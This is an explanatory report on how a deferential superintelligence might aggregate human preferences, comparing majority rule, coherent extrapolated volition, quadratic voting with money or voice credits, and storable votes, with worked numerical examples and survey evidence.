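# Weighting people's say by how much they care or have at stake when a superintelligence defers to them

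## What majority rule leaves out when a superintelligence follows human choices

Suppose a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, willingly follows whatever rule people give it. People might ask it for deference, which means acting on what they collectively choose even where its own judgement differs. But people disagree, so their collective choice is undefined without an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many separate wishes into one decision. The most familiar is majority rule, in which each person has one vote of equal weight and the option with more votes wins.

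*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a study of language models that make recommendations to groups, distinguishes between carrying out a given rule for combining preferences correctly, choosing a rule when nobody has specified one, and having the authority to choose it. Even when everyone has stated their preferences in full, it remains open which rule to use and who has the authority to choose it. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal for what a superintelligence should do, that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

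The choice of voting rule matters less in an ordinary election because other institutions and practices limit what the winning side can do. *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) describes liberal democracy as majority rule combined with the protection of minority rights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, mention other limits on a bare majority, including parliamentary committees, vote trading, second chambers and courts that review legislation. Elections also recur, and officials act slowly. A superintelligence that carried out the winning option completely and at once would face none of these limits unless its designers built them in.

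The way companies train today's language models is a small-scale precedent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and training then pushes the language model towards high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when people disagree, this scoring is already an aggregation rule. They add that the harder the training pushes, the more a small gap in scores changes the model's behaviour, so an aggregation error that looked minor can grow. This problem would presumably be worse with a system that could reshape the world to fit a vote.

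### Sixty people against forty

Majority rule gives every vote the same weight, however much each voter cares. Political scientists call this the intensity problem. Kendall and Carey (1968) introduce it in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of the four have a preference but "don't much care", while the fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired and cares a lot.

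From here on, this report uses a larger example with 100 people and two options, A and B. Intensity means how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| People, and so votes | 60 | 40 |
| Intensity per person | 1 | 3 |
| Summed intensity | 60 | 120 |

If 60 people each prefer A with a strength of 1, and 40 each prefer B with a strength of 3, A wins the vote even though the total preference for B is twice as large (120 against 60). Comparing these totals assumes that everyone's preferences are measured in the same unit, so that a 3 for one person is three times a 1 for another. This is a large assumption, accepted for now and questioned later.

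Majority rule and summing intensities give different results when the minority's total intensity is larger than the majority's. If n people on the majority side have average intensity s, and m people on the minority side have average intensity t, this happens when mt > ns, or t/s > n/m. In a 60 to 40 split, the minority must therefore care more than 1.5 times as much on average. The threshold is barely above 1 at 51 to 49, and it is 9 at 90 to 10.

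Counting the same ballots differently would not help, because they don't record how strongly people care. If the intensities were swapped, so that the sixty had 3 each and the forty had 1, the vote would still be 60 to 40, but the sums would be 180 against 40. Halpern and colleagues extend this result to people who sometimes choose inconsistently. They show that two populations can produce identical comparison data and differ in total welfare, unless the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with the strength of the preference. A single comparison from each person also cannot distinguish a wholly indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposed preferences, but two comparisons from each person can, under mild conditions on how preferences are structured. So part of the loss comes from asking people too little, which is fixable. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden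 Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which training on human feedback gave minority groups less weight.

### Caring a lot and having a lot to lose

The 3s in the table measure how much the forty care, which may not match how much they stand to lose. A person's stake is how much a decision affects her interests, whatever she feels about it. She can care a lot about a decision that barely affects her, or care little about one that affects her greatly.

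The intensity of a person's preference can differ greatly from their stake in the outcome. A woman might be furious about the colour a distant town has chosen for its bridge, yet have almost no stake in it because she will never cross or see the bridge. A man might mildly favour a proposed factory because it could bring a bus route, unaware that it would poison the well that supplies his only drinking water. His stake is enormous, but his preference is weak and goes against his own interests.

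Brighouse and Fleurbaey want people's power over a decision to grow with their stakes, but they say that strong feeling is not enough to earn anyone extra power. They also discuss women who support decisions that confirm their own subordination because their preferences have adapted to it. The man with the well would change his mind as soon as somebody told him about the poison, but information alone may not change the women's preferences. It is much less clear what to tell them, or whether anyone is entitled to overrule them.

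A rule that adds up the intensity of people's preferences would therefore give the angry woman a good deal of say over the bridge and count the man as favouring the factory. Both results are correct if collective choice is meant to follow people's wishes, but mistaken if it is meant to serve their interests. Correcting them would require someone else to judge what each person's interests are.

### Where a number for intensity could come from

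Economists usually get such numbers from choices between gambles, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s. Suppose Nora would most like a park at the end of her street, then the street as it is, then a car park. We score the park 100 and the car park 0. To score the present street, we offer her a choice between keeping it for certain and taking a lottery with probability p of the park and 1 − p of the car park. We raise p until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at p = 0.8, the present street scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. The car park would then be 80 points worse for Nora than the present street and the park 20 points better, so she minds the car park four times as much as she would welcome the park.

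Numbers of this sort are cardinal utilities, which record the relative sizes of one person's preferences as well as their order. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the car park is set at −50 and the park at 350, the same lottery places the street at 0.8 × 350 + 0.2 × (−50) = 270. The step from car park to street is now 320 and the step from street to park is 80, still a ratio of four to one. In general, replacing a utility u with au + b, where a is positive, leaves every choice between gambles the same.

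The gambles give meaning to the claim that Nora's dislike of the car park is four times her liking for the park, but not to the claim that her dislike is three times her neighbour's. If we divide each of the forty B supporters' numbers by 3, which is as legitimate as switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the sums become 60 for A and 40 for B. A now wins, although nobody's behaviour has changed. The case for B therefore rests on a common unit for comparing people, which gambles do not supply.

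There is also a standing objection to using gambles to measure strength of feeling at all. Someone who dislikes risk will require a high p before she gives up the certain street, and the method records her caution as a strong preference for that street.

### When counting heads works, and when it does not

Majority rule looks better when the two sides care by more similar amounts. If they care equally on average, the larger group also has the larger total, so a vote identifies the option with the larger total without anyone having to measure or compare how much people care. Individuals can still differ widely, as long as those who care most aren't concentrated on one side. In the running example, the forty could care 1.4 times as much as the sixty and A would still have the larger total, 60 to 56.

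Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend equal votes at general elections because they think it reasonable to assume that citizens have comparable stakes in them. That seems fair, since a general election bundles hundreds of questions into one choice. It is harder to believe that stakes are comparable on a single question, such as whether to flood one valley for a reservoir. A superintelligence could put thousands of single questions to the public, and very unequal stakes would then be far more common than they are at general elections.

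Majority rule fails when a minority cares intensely about a decision and the majority hardly cares at all. If this happens once, the losers can expect to be on the winning side of something else. It is much worse when the same people lose every time. Suppose the same sixty people outvote the same forty on ten decisions. Everyone has intensity 1 on every decision, except that the forty have intensity 3 on the tenth. Adding intensities would give the sixty the first nine decisions and the forty the tenth, by 120 to 60. Majority rule gives the sixty all ten, so the forty's 400 votes change no outcome, even though each vote has the same weight as anyone else's. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majoritarians cannot explain what is unequal about the position of such a persistent minority, because their view of power leaves out the power that comes from numbers.

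Ordinary elections take some account of how much people care, though crudely and by accident, because voting takes some effort and nearly indifferent people often stay home. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a 40% minority with high stakes facing a 60% majority with low stakes, and observe that the minority wins if enough of the majority don't vote. With 100 voters, 21 absentees are enough. A superintelligence could easily remove this effect by making it effortless for everyone to answer, or by predicting their answers. It would then count all 60 mild preferences at full weight, and the minority would lose.

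According to reading notes on *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, the political theorist Robert Dahl held that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the intensity problem, and that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate does so. The Senate, for example, gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they care about the question. Dahl's pessimism is harder to apply to a rule under which the ballot itself carries information about intensity, although such a rule needs a source for that information.

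### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is the best-known attempt to say what a superintelligence should take from humanity as a whole, and it departs from majority rule on this point. The system would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that these extrapolated wishes agree. This is not quite deference in the sense above, because the system follows a prediction of improved choices rather than the choices people actually make. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky describes Fred's decision as being for box A and his "volition" as being for box B. Extrapolation would also handle the case of the man with the well, since his extrapolated wishes would take the poison into account. But extrapolation alone would not settle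 how to combine his wishes with other people's.

Yudkowsky's proposal relies on "coherence", roughly the strength of agreement among people's extrapolated wishes, and he denied that this amounts to a majority vote. He wrote that if 60% of humanity had only a weak and muddled preference, it might be "countered" by just 10% whose opposing preference was strong and free of muddle. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Coherence rises when more people agree and when their wishes are backed by stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and active disagreement lowers it.

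If intensities simply added up, each person in the 10% would need to care more than six times as much as each person in the 60% to outweigh them. The muddle in the 60%'s preference lowers that threshold by some unstated amount. Yudkowsky asked for less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so "countered" may mean that the 10% can block what the 60% prefer without being able to choose what happens instead. Such a rule would help the forty in the running example most if B meant leaving things alone.

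It is unclear how firmly he held any of these views. Later in the same essay he made the rules about coherence optional, because he feared that a built-in requirement to compromise would be nearly impossible to remove. He also granted that a coherent 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declined to rule this out in advance because he thought writing in a bill of rights would amount to the programmers taking over the world.

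Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, has a later account titled *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. It keeps the remark about strength and drops the percentages. The result is "not necessarily a majority vote", because a few people with a strong extrapolated preference may balance many with a weak one. For example, most of humanity would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. Arbital adapts this mechanism to people from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model" for uncertainty between ethical theories. In that model, each theory has a limited amount of influence and can use much of it on the decision that matters most to it.

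Weighting preferences by strength does not by itself protect minorities. Arbital also considers a humanity in which 90% would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves so much that their gains outweigh even a minority's strong objection. A note that Yudkowsky added in 2023, crediting Thomas Cederborg, describes the opposite danger. In Bostrom's original version, bargaining starts from a baseline in which each party has some chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. An ordinary person's expected value at the baseline is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 99% would give up the entire future in exchange for being left unharmed.

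Neither text gives a formula for strength. Yudkowsky called muddle and its companion quantities "ad hoc" and expected to replace them, and the Arbital page does not say how to measure a strong preference. Both therefore leave open whether B prevails in the case of the sixty and the forty.

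## Quadratic voting: paying the square of the votes cast

Under quadratic voting, casting v votes on an issue costs v squared. People may cast as many votes as they are willing to pay for, so their votes show how much they care as well as which side they are on. In 2012 the economist Glen Weyl proposed the rule for choices between two options, and he worked out the theory with the statistician Steven Lalley. The idea of charges that rise with the square is older. In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2018) credit Theodore Groves and John Ledyard with first suggesting such charges for collective decisions, and Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser with the first version of the argument that the square is the right price.

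### Who pays what

Each voter picks an option and decides how many votes to buy for it. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Voters can also buy fractions, so half a vote costs 0.25. The side with more votes wins, and the payments are pooled and returned to the voters. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2015) describes a simple version in which each person receives the average of what everyone else paid. A voter's payment doesn't affect her own refund, so the refund gives her no reason to buy more or fewer votes.

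People can pay in dollars or in voice credits, artificial money that everyone receives in equal amounts and can spend only on votes. This choice matters a great deal for fairness, but the basic argument is the same either way. For now, u stands for a person's intensity, measured in the unit she pays in.

Suppose a voter gains u if her option wins and loses u if it doesn't, so that switching the result is worth 2u to her. A vote is pivotal when it changes the outcome. She takes the chance p that one more vote will be pivotal as given, much as a shopper takes the price of bread as given. Buying v votes then brings her an expected benefit of 2puv and costs her v². She chooses v to maximize

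2puv − v².

The slope of this expression is 2pu − 2v, which is zero at v = pu. So she buys votes in proportion to her intensity.

Each extra vote brings a voter the same expected benefit but costs more than the one before, so she stops when the next fraction of a vote costs as much as it is worth to her. Because that cost rises in proportion to the number of votes she already has, someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes and pays nine times as much.

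In the running example, with p = 0.1, the result is as follows.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 |
| Intensity per person | 1 | 3 |
| Votes each person buys | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Payment per person | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Total votes | 6 | 12 |

B wins by 12 votes to 6, the same two-to-one ratio as the summed intensities of 120 and 60. Changing p scales both totals equally, so at p = 0.01 B would still win, by 1.2 votes to 0.6.

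The pot holds 4.2, so each person gets back about 0.042. Counting the refund, each A supporter gains about 0.03 from the payments and each B supporter loses about 0.05. That gain hardly compensates the A supporters, since switching the result would be worth 2 to each of them.

### Why other prices fail

If every vote costs the same, a voter compares that price with 2pu, the expected value of one more vote. She buys as many votes as she can if the value is higher than the price, and none if it is lower. Suppose p = 0.1 and each vote costs 0.8. A vote is worth 0.2 to a person with intensity 1 and 0.6 to a person with intensity 3, so all 100 people in the running example buy nothing. If a person with intensity 5 joined them, she would value a vote at 1, buy without limit and decide the matter for everybody.

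A steeper price has the opposite fault, giving strong preferences too little weight. If v votes cost v³, the voter maximizes 2puv − v³ and buys √(2pu/3) votes. Her votes grow with the square root of her intensity, so someone who cares four times as much casts only twice as many. Suppose the forty B supporters care with strength 2 instead of 3. The summed intensities are then 60 for A and 80 for B, but the votes are in the ratio 60 to 40√2, or about 60 to 57, so A wins.

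More generally, if v votes cost v to the power a, with a above 1, the number of votes a person casts is proportional to u to the power 1/(a − 1). The totals below are for the same sixty people with intensity 1 and forty with intensity 2, scaled so that the sixty always have 60 votes.

| Price of v votes | Votes from a person with intensity 2, per vote from a person with intensity 1 | Total for A | Total for B |
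|---|---|---|---|
| v to the power 1.5 | 4 | 60 | 160 |
| v squared | 2 | 60 | 80 |
| v cubed | 1.41 | 60 | 57 |
| v to the power 11 | 1.07 | 60 | 43 |

As the power rises, everyone's votes approach the same number and the rule approaches majority rule. As it falls towards 1, the voter with the most intense preference becomes a dictator. The price in the first row gives the right winner here, but it exaggerates strong preferences and can give the wrong winner elsewhere. If eighty people of intensity 1 opposed twenty of intensity 3, the eighty would have the greater total intensity, 80 to 60, but the twenty would win the vote by a ratio of 180 to 80.

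Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that only a quadratic price selects the option with the larger total intensity for every p, every number of voters and every pattern of intensities. They consider prices that are the same for both sides and rise smoothly with the number of votes, at a rate that never falls, and they assume that all voters agree on p and take it as given. Other prices also select the option with the larger total intensity in many cases. The cubic price, for instance, still favours B in the original running example, by about 69 to 60.

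The proof in their 2015 paper constructs a counterexample to every other pricing rule. Suppose a rule leads a person who cares k times as much to buy more than k times as many votes. Then a small group of people who care a lot can outvote a large group who care a little, even when the large group has slightly more total intensity. If the rule leads her to buy fewer than k times as many, the large group can outvote the small one even when the small group has slightly more total intensity.

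### What happens in a large electorate

In reality p depends on how everyone else votes, so *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* treats the vote as a game among N people. Each person's u is drawn independently from a distribution that has a finite range and is known to everyone. Each person knows her own u but nobody else's, is risk-neutral, and cares only about the result and her payment. Very close votes produce a result in between the two options, as if a recount might overturn the winner.

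In an equilibrium, nobody could gain by changing only their own votes. Lalley and Weyl study equilibria in which people with the same intensity buy the same number of votes. They prove that in all such equilibria the expected waste approaches zero as the number of voters, N, grows. Waste is 0 if the option with the larger total intensity always wins and 1 if it always loses, and mistakes count for more when the totals are further apart.

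When the average u isn't zero, the waste falls as 1/N, so ten times as many voters means about a tenth of the waste. Lalley and Weyl proved this rate in their 2015 paper, but only conjectured it for the special case in which the average is exactly zero and the two sides balance in expectation.

The 1/N rate comes from the small chance that a single extreme voter overturns the result. Suppose the average voter favours A. In a large electorate, ordinary voters each buy on the order of 1/N votes, so A's lead settles near a fixed number of votes however many people take part. If the recount zone is narrow enough, one extreme supporter of B could find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn that lead alone. Such a voter turns up with a probability of roughly 1/N, and the wrong option then wins. This risk also gives A's supporters a reason to keep buying votes. So p differs between voters,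 although it is nearly the same for all but the most extreme.

The 2015 paper gives heuristic estimates of the waste for a stylized version of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, adjusted so that the two sides balance on average. The waste is about 4.5% with 101 voters and 0.0045% with 100,001. The paper predicts that waste would fall more slowly if there is no upper limit to how much people can care. With a spread of intensities like that of American incomes, it would fall only as 1/√N, so it would still be several per cent with many thousands of voters but negligible with millions.

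A vote by all of humanity would be large enough for either rate. But at that size, an ordinary voter in an unbalanced vote should buy about one eight-billionth of a vote, and she would lose almost nothing by buying a hundred times that amount. The result would therefore depend on how many votes people buy when, in theory, they have almost no reason to choose one number over another.

### Testing the assumptions

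The theorem about large electorates assumes independent private values. "Private" means that each person knows what the result is worth to her and would learn nothing relevant from anyone else. The man whose well the factory would poison violates this assumption because he doesn't know about the poisoning. He would buy a few votes for the factory, and quadratic pricing would accurately count his mistaken preference.

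"Independent" means that one person's intensity gives no information about another's, once the overall distribution is known. A flood or a food scare can change the intensities of a whole region at once, leaving everyone unsure about the distribution. The 2015 paper summarizes Weyl's calculations for several such cases. In these cases, quadratic voting was usually not fully efficient even in arbitrarily large populations, but the waste never exceeded 10% and it nearly always did much better than majority rule. These results come from worked examples and have not been proved in general.

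A disagreement about p could do more damage. If the sixty in the running example think their votes are slightly more than twice as likely to be pivotal as the forty do, say p = 0.21 against 0.1, they cast 12.6 votes to the forty's 12 and A wins. Organized groups have an incentive to tell their members that the race is close, so the two sides' beliefs may well differ.

A superintelligence could help by announcing one estimate of p to everybody. The estimate wouldn't have to be accurate, because quadratic pricing selects the right option for any positive p that people share. But people would have to believe it, and anyone who suspected it was wrong would have reason to use their own figure.

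The derivation also assumes that voting takes no effort. Suppose ninety people prefer A with intensity 1 and ten prefer B with intensity 5. With p = 0.1, A should win by 9 votes to 5. But a voter who buys the optimal number of votes has a net gain of only p²u², which is 0.01 for an A supporter and 0.25 for a B supporter. If voting takes effort worth 0.02, the ninety A supporters don't vote and B wins 5 to 0. The effort of voting helps an intense minority under majority rule, but quadratic voting already accounts for intensity, so effort makes intensity count twice. A superintelligence that made voting effortless would therefore improve the result under quadratic voting.

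The case for quadratic voting also depends on the assumption that people buy votes to change the result. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) think that social and psychological forces would most plausibly determine how people vote, and that their behaviour would show few features of equilibrium play. This seems likely to be right about a very large electorate, where people have so little self-interested reason to buy votes.

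Quadratic voting may still work when people vote to express themselves, because it only requires that people buy votes in proportion to how much they care about the result. If everyone buys ten times as many votes as they "should", the winner is unchanged. Lalley and Weyl report roughly this pattern in laboratory and field experiments, where people bought too many votes on average but in proportion to their values. The vote would be skewed if one side enjoyed expressing itself more than the other. For example, a movement whose members bought votes to show loyalty would gain weight even if they cared no more about the result.

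Quadratic voting also rewards collusion and false identities, because two people who buy one vote each pay 2 in total, while one person who buys two votes pays 4.

### The objection about wealth

When votes are bought with money, u is what a person is willing to pay, which depends partly on how much money she has. Let g be how much winning matters to her, on a scale that allows comparison between people, and let b be how much one more dollar matters to her on the same scale. Then u = g/b, and she buys pg/b votes. An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so she buys more votes than a poor person who cares just as much.

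Suppose sixty poor people prefer A and forty rich people prefer B. Winning matters 1 unit to each rich person and g units to each poor person, and a dollar matters a quarter as much to the rich as to the poor. Under quadratic voting, each rich person therefore buys four times as many votes as a poor person who cares equally about winning, so the forty cast as many votes as 160 such poor people would. Whether quadratic voting or majority rule does better depends on g.

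| How much winning matters to each poor person | Option with the larger total | Majority rule selects | Quadratic voting with money selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 2/3 | B | A | B |
| Between 2/3 and 8/3 | A | A | B |
| More than 8/3 | A | A | A |

In the first row, quadratic voting protects an intense minority, but in the second it lets a rich minority defeat a poorer majority that cares more in total. Neither rule is always better when rich and poor want different things. If rich and poor have the same spread of preferences, the problem disappears, because the voters in each class choose the right option, which is the same for both.

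The distortion could be enormous in a vote of all humanity. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, as economists often assume, the number of votes a person buys is proportional to how much they care multiplied by their wealth. Someone with a thousand times her neighbour's wealth would buy a thousand times as many votes even if both cared equally.

Economists who defend willingness to pay reply that if B supporters would pay more for B than A supporters would for A, the winners could compensate the losers and leave everyone better off. But the voting rule doesn't require the winners to do so. The refund in the running example gave each A supporter a net 0.03 for losing a decision worth 2. The rule also doesn't help with questions purely about distribution. If the proposal is to move $1,000 from one group to another, one group should be willing to pay $1,000 to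 pass it and the other $1,000 to block it, so the vote is a tie whichever group is poorer.

One could instead charge poorer people less. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, the right price is a share of each person's wealth, say 1% for one vote, 4% for two and 9% for three. But then somebody has to decide how much a dollar matters to each person, which is partly a moral judgement. Ordinary quadratic voting is attractive because nobody has to make such judgements.

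The objection is also about influence itself, whichever option wins. People can reasonably want an equal opportunity to influence decisions that bind them all. If Ann and Bob are equally rich and Ann buys more votes, Bob can hardly complain, because he could have bought as many at the same sacrifice. A poor person would have to sacrifice more than a rich one to buy the same votes, and so has grounds to complain. At the extreme, people too poor to buy any votes are in much the same position as people whom the law forbids to vote.

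Money also influences majority elections through donations and lobbying. Letting people buy votes openly might reduce that influence, though this would need evidence. Even if it did, a government that wrote an advantage for the rich into its voting rule would send poorer citizens a worse message than one that failed to keep money out of campaigns.

### What equal voice credits repair and what they give up

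Voice credits remove the effect of wealth by giving everyone the same budget. Casting more votes on one issue leaves a person fewer for the others. Suppose a person has 100 credits, faces several decisions and thinks a vote is equally likely to be pivotal on each. Her best plan is to cast votes in proportion to how strongly she feels about each decision, scaled so that their squares add up to 100.

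Quadratic voting partly helps the persistent minority from the previous section, where the forty had intensity 3 on the tenth of ten decisions and every other intensity was 1. Each of the sixty spends 10 credits per decision, which buys about 3.16 votes. Each of the forty spends half her credits on the tenth decision, which buys 7.07 votes, and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, which buys 2.36 votes on each.

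| | Votes from the sixty | Votes from the forty |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine decisions | 190 | 94 |
| The tenth decision | 190 | 283 |

The sixty win the first nine decisions and the forty win the tenth, the same results as adding up the intensities. Everyone also has the same opportunity to influence every decision. This makes the objection about legitimacy much weaker, because the forty win the tenth decision by giving up influence that everyone had in equal amounts.

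However, the vote ratios are a little off. On the tenth decision, the true totals of intensity are 120 to 60, or two to one, but the votes are closer to three to two. Because the forty spent so much on one decision, they get 2.36 votes for each unit of intensity, while the sixty get 3.16.

Now suppose the forty have intensity 3 on all ten decisions. They split their credits evenly, cast 3.16 votes each on every decision, and lose each one by 190 votes to 126, although the summed intensities favour them by 120 to 60. With equal credits, a person's votes reflect how her concerns compare with one another but not how much she cares overall. A person who is mildly interested in one decision and indifferent to the other nine can put all 100 credits on it and cast ten votes. Equal budgets therefore implicitly introduce a common scale for comparing people.

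Lalley and Weyl handle this by assuming that society regards the distribution of credits as fair, and by defining the best outcome as the one with the greatest total value measured in credits. Under that definition, their theorem also holds for voice credits, but it does not show that a credit is worth the same to everyone.

They also assume that there are many decisions, each small enough for a saved credit to keep a steady value. This may be the assumption that fits a superintelligence worst, because people might face one irreversible decision that matters more to nearly everyone than all the others together. Nearly everyone would then spend the whole budget on it and cast ten votes, so the rule would give them equal say regardless of how much each cared.

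### Surveys and trials

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from opinion surveys. These usually use Likert scales, which offer a range of answers such as "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favour". Nothing limits how many strong answers a person can give, so people who care a lot and people who are merely loyal to a party can give the same answer. A quadratic survey gives respondents a budget to divide among the issues, so they have to choose which ones to express strong views on.

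Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues tested this on members of an American online panel in February 2016 (*Quadratic voting in the wild*, 2017). They randomly assigned people to take a seven-point Likert survey, a quadratic survey, or both, one after the other, with about 1,050 to 1,100 people ending up in each group. Everyone answered questions about the same ten policies, including background checks for gun buyers, the minimum wage and a ban on abortion. Those taking the quadratic survey had 100 credits to spend.

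| | Likert only | Quadratic only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 68% | 65% |
| Average time spent answering | 102 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Average number of revisions | 1 | 5 |
| Satisfaction out of 10 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Quarfoot and colleagues take the extra revisions as a sign of thought, and some may well be, but people also have to revise when they run out of credits. Better evidence comes from asking respondents which issues they wanted information about so that they might act on them. About 42% of a policy's strongest supporters on the Likert survey asked for information. The quadratic survey separated a similar group of strong supporters into those who cast only three votes, who were less likely to ask, and those who cast more, who were more likely to.

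Respondents also cast fewer votes of exactly zero than expected, perhaps because they spent spare credits on issues they didn't care about. If so, some votes reflected a wish to use up the budget. The surveys came from Collective Decision Engines, a company that Lalley and Weyl had founded with the legal scholar Eric Posner and Kevin Slavin, one of the study's co-authors.

*Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) reports a stronger test, which compared survey answers with actions that took money or effort. The researchers randomly assigned 3,551 Americans, from a panel designed to represent the population, to a Likert survey, a Likert survey that also asked how important each issue was to them personally, or a quadratic survey with 100 credits for ten issues. Respondents could then give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to campaign groups on either side of gun control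 or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them completed a second round, in which they could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could reward or punish another participant for the causes that participant had supported.

Votes in the quadratic survey predicted donations better than Likert answers did. In the second round, the estimated relationship between answers and behaviour was at least twice as strong for the quadratic survey as for the plain Likert survey. Adding importance questions to the Likert survey strengthened its relationship by at most half. But with the smaller sample, the researchers could not rule out that the quadratic survey and the Likert survey with importance questions did equally well. About 6% of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1% in the other groups.

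Cavaillé and colleagues also warn that two people who each spend 9 credits on a proposal may not care about it equally. Their results show that votes help sort people by how likely they are to act, but a person's willingness to give up part of a prize also depends on how much they need the money.

No vote in either survey decided anything, so p was zero. The studies test whether people report their priorities better when they have a budget and each extra vote uses more of it than the last. They provide little evidence about strategic voting, or about whether the right option would win when the result matters.

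Bassetti, Chen and Dias came closer to real decisions with a small pilot in Brisbane, Australia, reported in *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* They randomly assigned suburbs to a Likert or a quadratic survey, sent councillors a summary of the results, and compared residents' preferences with the councillors' votes on ten policies. Preferences and votes matched about equally well under both methods, with a slope of 0.74 for the quadratic survey and 0.71 for the Likert survey. The pilot covered fewer than thirty councillors, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The councillors might also have distrusted the survey, or followed their party regardless of the results.

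## Storable votes: saving influence for the decisions that matter most

Storable votes, like voice credits, let people give up influence on one decision to gain influence on another. Each person has a fixed stock of votes and may spread them unevenly over several decisions. Each extra vote on one decision always leaves one fewer for the others, whereas the number of voice credits needed rises with the square of the votes cast.

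The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes with the Governing Council of the European Central Bank in mind, which met every month to decide whether to change interest rates (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006, *An experimental study of storable votes*). Cumulative voting, an older, related rule, lets people give several votes to one candidate in a single election with many candidates. Illinois used it to elect its lower house until 1980, and companies often use it to elect their boards.

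### Five people and two proposals

Suppose five people each have two votes to spread over two proposals. Three oppose both proposals equally and cast one vote against each. The other two support the first proposal and don't care about the second, so they each cast both votes for the first. The first proposal passes by 4 votes to 3, and the second fails by 3 to 0. Under majority rule, both would have failed.

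If the three opponents also care most about the first proposal, they can each put both votes there and defeat it by 6 to 4. A minority can therefore win a decision when the majority spends its votes elsewhere, but a majority that cares enough can still outvote it.

If everyone spends all their votes on the first proposal, nobody has any left for the second. Later versions of the rule avoid this by giving each person one regular vote on every decision, plus a stock of bonus votes to add to any decisions they like.

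### When to spend and when to save

Often the decisions come one after another, and a person learns how much she cares about each only when it arrives. Suppose she cares about today's decision with intensity u, meaning here the whole difference to her between winning and losing. She chooses the number of votes x that maximizes

u × W(x) + S(x),

where W(x) is her chance of winning today if she casts x votes, and S(x) is what she can expect from later decisions with the votes she has left. More votes today raise W and lower S. A higher u gives more weight to winning today, so the best x either rises or stays the same. Because votes come in whole numbers, it rises in steps, with a threshold of intensity at each step.

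Casella and colleagues calculated these thresholds for small groups in which every intensity from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In one example, six people each have three bonus votes to use over three decisions. In equilibrium, a person casts only her regular vote on the first decision if her intensity is below 54. She adds one bonus vote between 54 and 64, two between 64 and 76, and all three above 76. She saves her bonus votes on a decision of average importance because something that matters more to her will probably come up.

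These steps exist because an extra vote does not always have the same chance of being pivotal. Suppose instead that each extra vote had the same chance p of changing the outcome, on either of two decisions and however many votes she had already cast. With B votes to divide and intensities u₁ and u₂, putting x votes on the first decision would bring her

p u₁ x + p u₂ (B − x) = p u₂ B + p (u₁ − u₂) x.

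This is linear in x, so if u₁ is even slightly larger than u₂, every vote she moves to the first decision leaves her better off, and she should put all B votes there. Under quadratic voting she would stop partway, because each extra vote on a decision uses more credits than the last, but storable votes have no such increase.

Two people facing two decisions are in this position. An extra vote today raises a person's chance of being pivotal today by as much as it lowers her chance tomorrow. Whatever the other person does, her best plan is to spend all her bonus votes today if her intensity is above 50 and save them all if it is below.

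### One bonus vote for a large electorate

Something similar happens in a very large electorate, because one person's few votes hardly affect how close the result is. Casella and Sanchez report in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that when people's intensities are independent, a voter with several bonus votes should put them all on one proposal. A referendum therefore needs only a simple version of the rule, in which each voter gets one regular vote on each proposal and a single bonus vote to use on any one of them.

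This version can protect the persistent minority in the earlier example, where sixty people have intensity 1 on all ten decisions and forty have intensity 3 on the tenth and 1 on the rest. The forty use their bonus votes on the tenth decision and cast 80 votes there. If the sixty spread their bonus votes evenly, they cast 66 votes on each decision. The forty then win the tenth by 80 to 66 and lose the others by 66 to 40. Adding up intensities would produce the same winners.

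But a small change in how much people care could reverse this result, because a single bonus vote shows which decision a person ranks highest but not by how much. If the sixty cared slightly more about the tenth decision, say 1.01 instead of 1, each of them should use her bonus vote there too. They would then win it by 120 votes to 80, although the summed intensities would still favour the forty by 120 to 60.6. With voice credits, the same change would leave the forty ahead by about 283 votes to 191.

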